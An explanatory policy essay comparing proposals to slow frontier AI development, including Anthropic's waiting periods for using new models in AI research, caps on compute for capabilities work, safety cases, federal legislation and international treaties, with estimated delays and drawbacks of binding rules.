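The delay would be modest. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They found that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out, delays superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little because they can continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

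In these results, the total delay is therefore only two or three times the length of the wait, however many models a company builds. At the ratio for the 60-day wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of almost six months. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but his proposal would not delay superintelligence that long unless the agency lengthened the wait.

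A developer might also avoid the rule by releasing models in small steps, so that none is "significantly" more capable than the last. Comparing each new model with the best one that has completed its wait could prevent this. The AI Futures Project suggests a simpler rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents Anthropic's choice of only 14 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The mathematician Olle Häggström takes a harsher view in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do.

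### Caps on computing power

Governments could also limit the inputs to AI research, such as computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies have large amounts of it.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving capabilities at 15%. Each company would log and classify every job its chips run, then publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their illustration, a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities and 19% for customers moves most of the amount above the cap to customers and some to safety. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

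| Rule | Who suggests it | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Anthropic, as a trial | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Amodei, as a starting point | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Larsen and Dean | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

All three estimates come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so they could share the same errors.

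A cap eases two of the pressures that keep a series of decisions going. A company can still earn money from its data centers by serving customers, so it gives up less by slowing down. Audited figures also let each company see whether its rivals are slowing down, which makes it harder to claim that those rivals will go ahead anyway.

The hardest part is deciding which work improves capabilities. Research on making a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that many cases are unclear. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks companies could evade such limits fairly easily.

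A percentage cap also gets weaker as a company grows. A company that goes from 64% to 15% cuts its capabilities research to less than a quarter of its old level, but if its total computing power doubles every year, that research is back at the old level after about two years. A cap based on the computing power a company had at the end of 2026 would avoid this, but researchers would still find ways to do more with the same chips.

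How companies use the freed computing power may matter as much as the cap. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modeled moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. This lowered the chance of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. But the model sets a deadline for every new capability, so it can't show what a long slowdown would achieve.

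### Where to start braking

Supporters of slower AI development disagree about whether to rely on safety cases or caps. Amodei wants to block models that reach certain capabilities without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Under a cap, companies would slow down even if no one had shown that a particular model was dangerous.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares relying on safety cases to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The driver may know where the edge is but have weaker brakes than expected. A car traveling at 90 km/h can stop in about 39 meters with good brakes but needs 78 meters if they are half as strong. A driver who trusts the brakes and starts braking 50 meters from the cliff would go over the edge at 54 km/h. A driver who had already slowed to 50 km/h would stop in 24 meters, even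 with the weak brakes.

Stopping an AI company may also take longer than planned. By the time a company is close to building a dangerous model, its computers hold most of what a thief would need to build one, and good security takes time to set up. Governments may have too little time left to negotiate an agreement. Westover adds that rivals have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, but slowing down now gives them evidence.

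Westover also doubts that safety cases can work yet, because nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Strict judges would then approve nothing, which would amount to a ban. Under commercial pressure, judges are more likely to be lenient, and companies would continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

A cap has the opposite weakness, because it slows development without specifying when to stop. Larsen and Dean concede that a one-year delay is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and want governments to use the year to prepare a more lasting policy. If governments wasted the year, companies would build the same dangerous models a year later.

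The argument for slowing down early seems stronger while risk assessment is so poor, because a cap gains time even when the assessors are wrong. Later, only a judgment about risk can show whether it is safe to speed up again. Companies could combine the cap with a rule against using the newest models for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean rate caps as about as good as such rules, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a rule about models works better in the long run.

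Häggström thinks all these measures are too weak. He imagines driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in a fog so thick that the driver can't see the edge. Slowing to 50 km/h is not enough, and the only safe choice is to stop. Whether he is right depends on how close the edge might be, which people in the debate disagree about.

### Taking the decision away from the developer

A company can drop its own rule, but it cannot repeal a law. In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

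1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal training.
3. Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies must wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
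5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

A law like this would remove the excuse that American rivals will go ahead anyway, because it would bind them too. It would also take some decisions away from the people who profit from them. But none of the five principles, as summarized by newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), limits the total risk, so a regulator could approve a long series of models that each seemed acceptable.

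Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance alone to shield companies from liability for harm. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. They matter because a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws would be hard to undo.

Only an international agreement could deal with the excuse that foreign rivals will go ahead. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* why such an agreement would be difficult. A simple halt ("red-lighting") is easier to design than "green-lighting", in which an international body approves further progress once it is safe. To judge a model's safety, that body might need to see secret algorithms, which countries would not want to share. The body might also concentrate power over AI in very few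 hands.

Better algorithms would also weaken a treaty over time. Suppose a country hides 1% of the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the hidden chips will be enough after just over four years. Limits on chips can therefore delay such a model by years, but they can't prevent it indefinitely unless algorithmic research also slows down.

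### When a binding rule does harm

Any rule strong enough to prevent a bad change of mind can also prevent a good one. Suppose the company in the worked example binds itself to stop after step 4, then learns that every risk is a tenth of what it feared. Another 44 steps would be worth taking, but the rule forbids them. A rule to stop when a step's risk exceeds 2.4% would let the company continue, but someone would have to estimate the risk at every step, under the pressure that the rule was meant to protect against.

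In Gan's model, fixing the share of computing power for safety before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, unless that research also makes AI more capable. This is reassuring about one kind of rule, but a law may contain worse mistakes. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its June proposal that people have only recently begun to learn how to evaluate and govern frontier AI. A law could require reviews every few years, but an expiry date would give companies a chance to lobby for weaker rules.

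Rules may also restrain careful developers more than careless ones. In the earlier example of three developers, the most careful one lowered the risk from 86% to 76% by competing, so a voluntary rule that only this developer obeyed could make everyone less safe. A law can also miss careless developers. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but only if the company earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. A reckless company with few customers and a research budget of $900 million would be exempt. Such limits spare small companies a burden they may not be able to bear, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's revenue.

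Carlsmith lists other ways restraint could do harm. It could help authoritarian governments catch up, or cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Progress could also build up during a slowdown and then arrive all at once. He still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably use a lot of restraint. He argues for at least "building the brakes", so that people can slow down if they get stronger evidence that they must. In his view, accepting that humanity might need to slow down to survive, but refusing to prepare for it, amounts to saying "our plan is to die" in those circumstances.

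Preparing the means to pause AI development commits nobody to using them, so it is easier to support than a pause. For the same reason, preparation cannot by itself prevent a series of decisions not to pause. A government with audited records of computing power, trained evaluators and a draft treaty could still decide at every step that it was too early to use them.

Leicht expects American politicians to slow AI development at some point, whether or not anyone has prepared a good method. Without one, he thinks they will use a blunt method, such as shutting down a company or two or banning new models. He wants experts to prepare three kinds of rules for use in sequence: limits on resources, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress. He admits that most of these are almost unworkable today.

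On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used its export control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to LawAI, a legal research group, this in practice required the company to withdraw the model from the public entirely. The order showed that a government can quickly take a decision away from a developer. But Anthropic could not have planned for it, because no rule set out in advance what would lead to such an order. Developers who object to binding rules should compare them with sudden orders like this one, as well as with having no government intervention.
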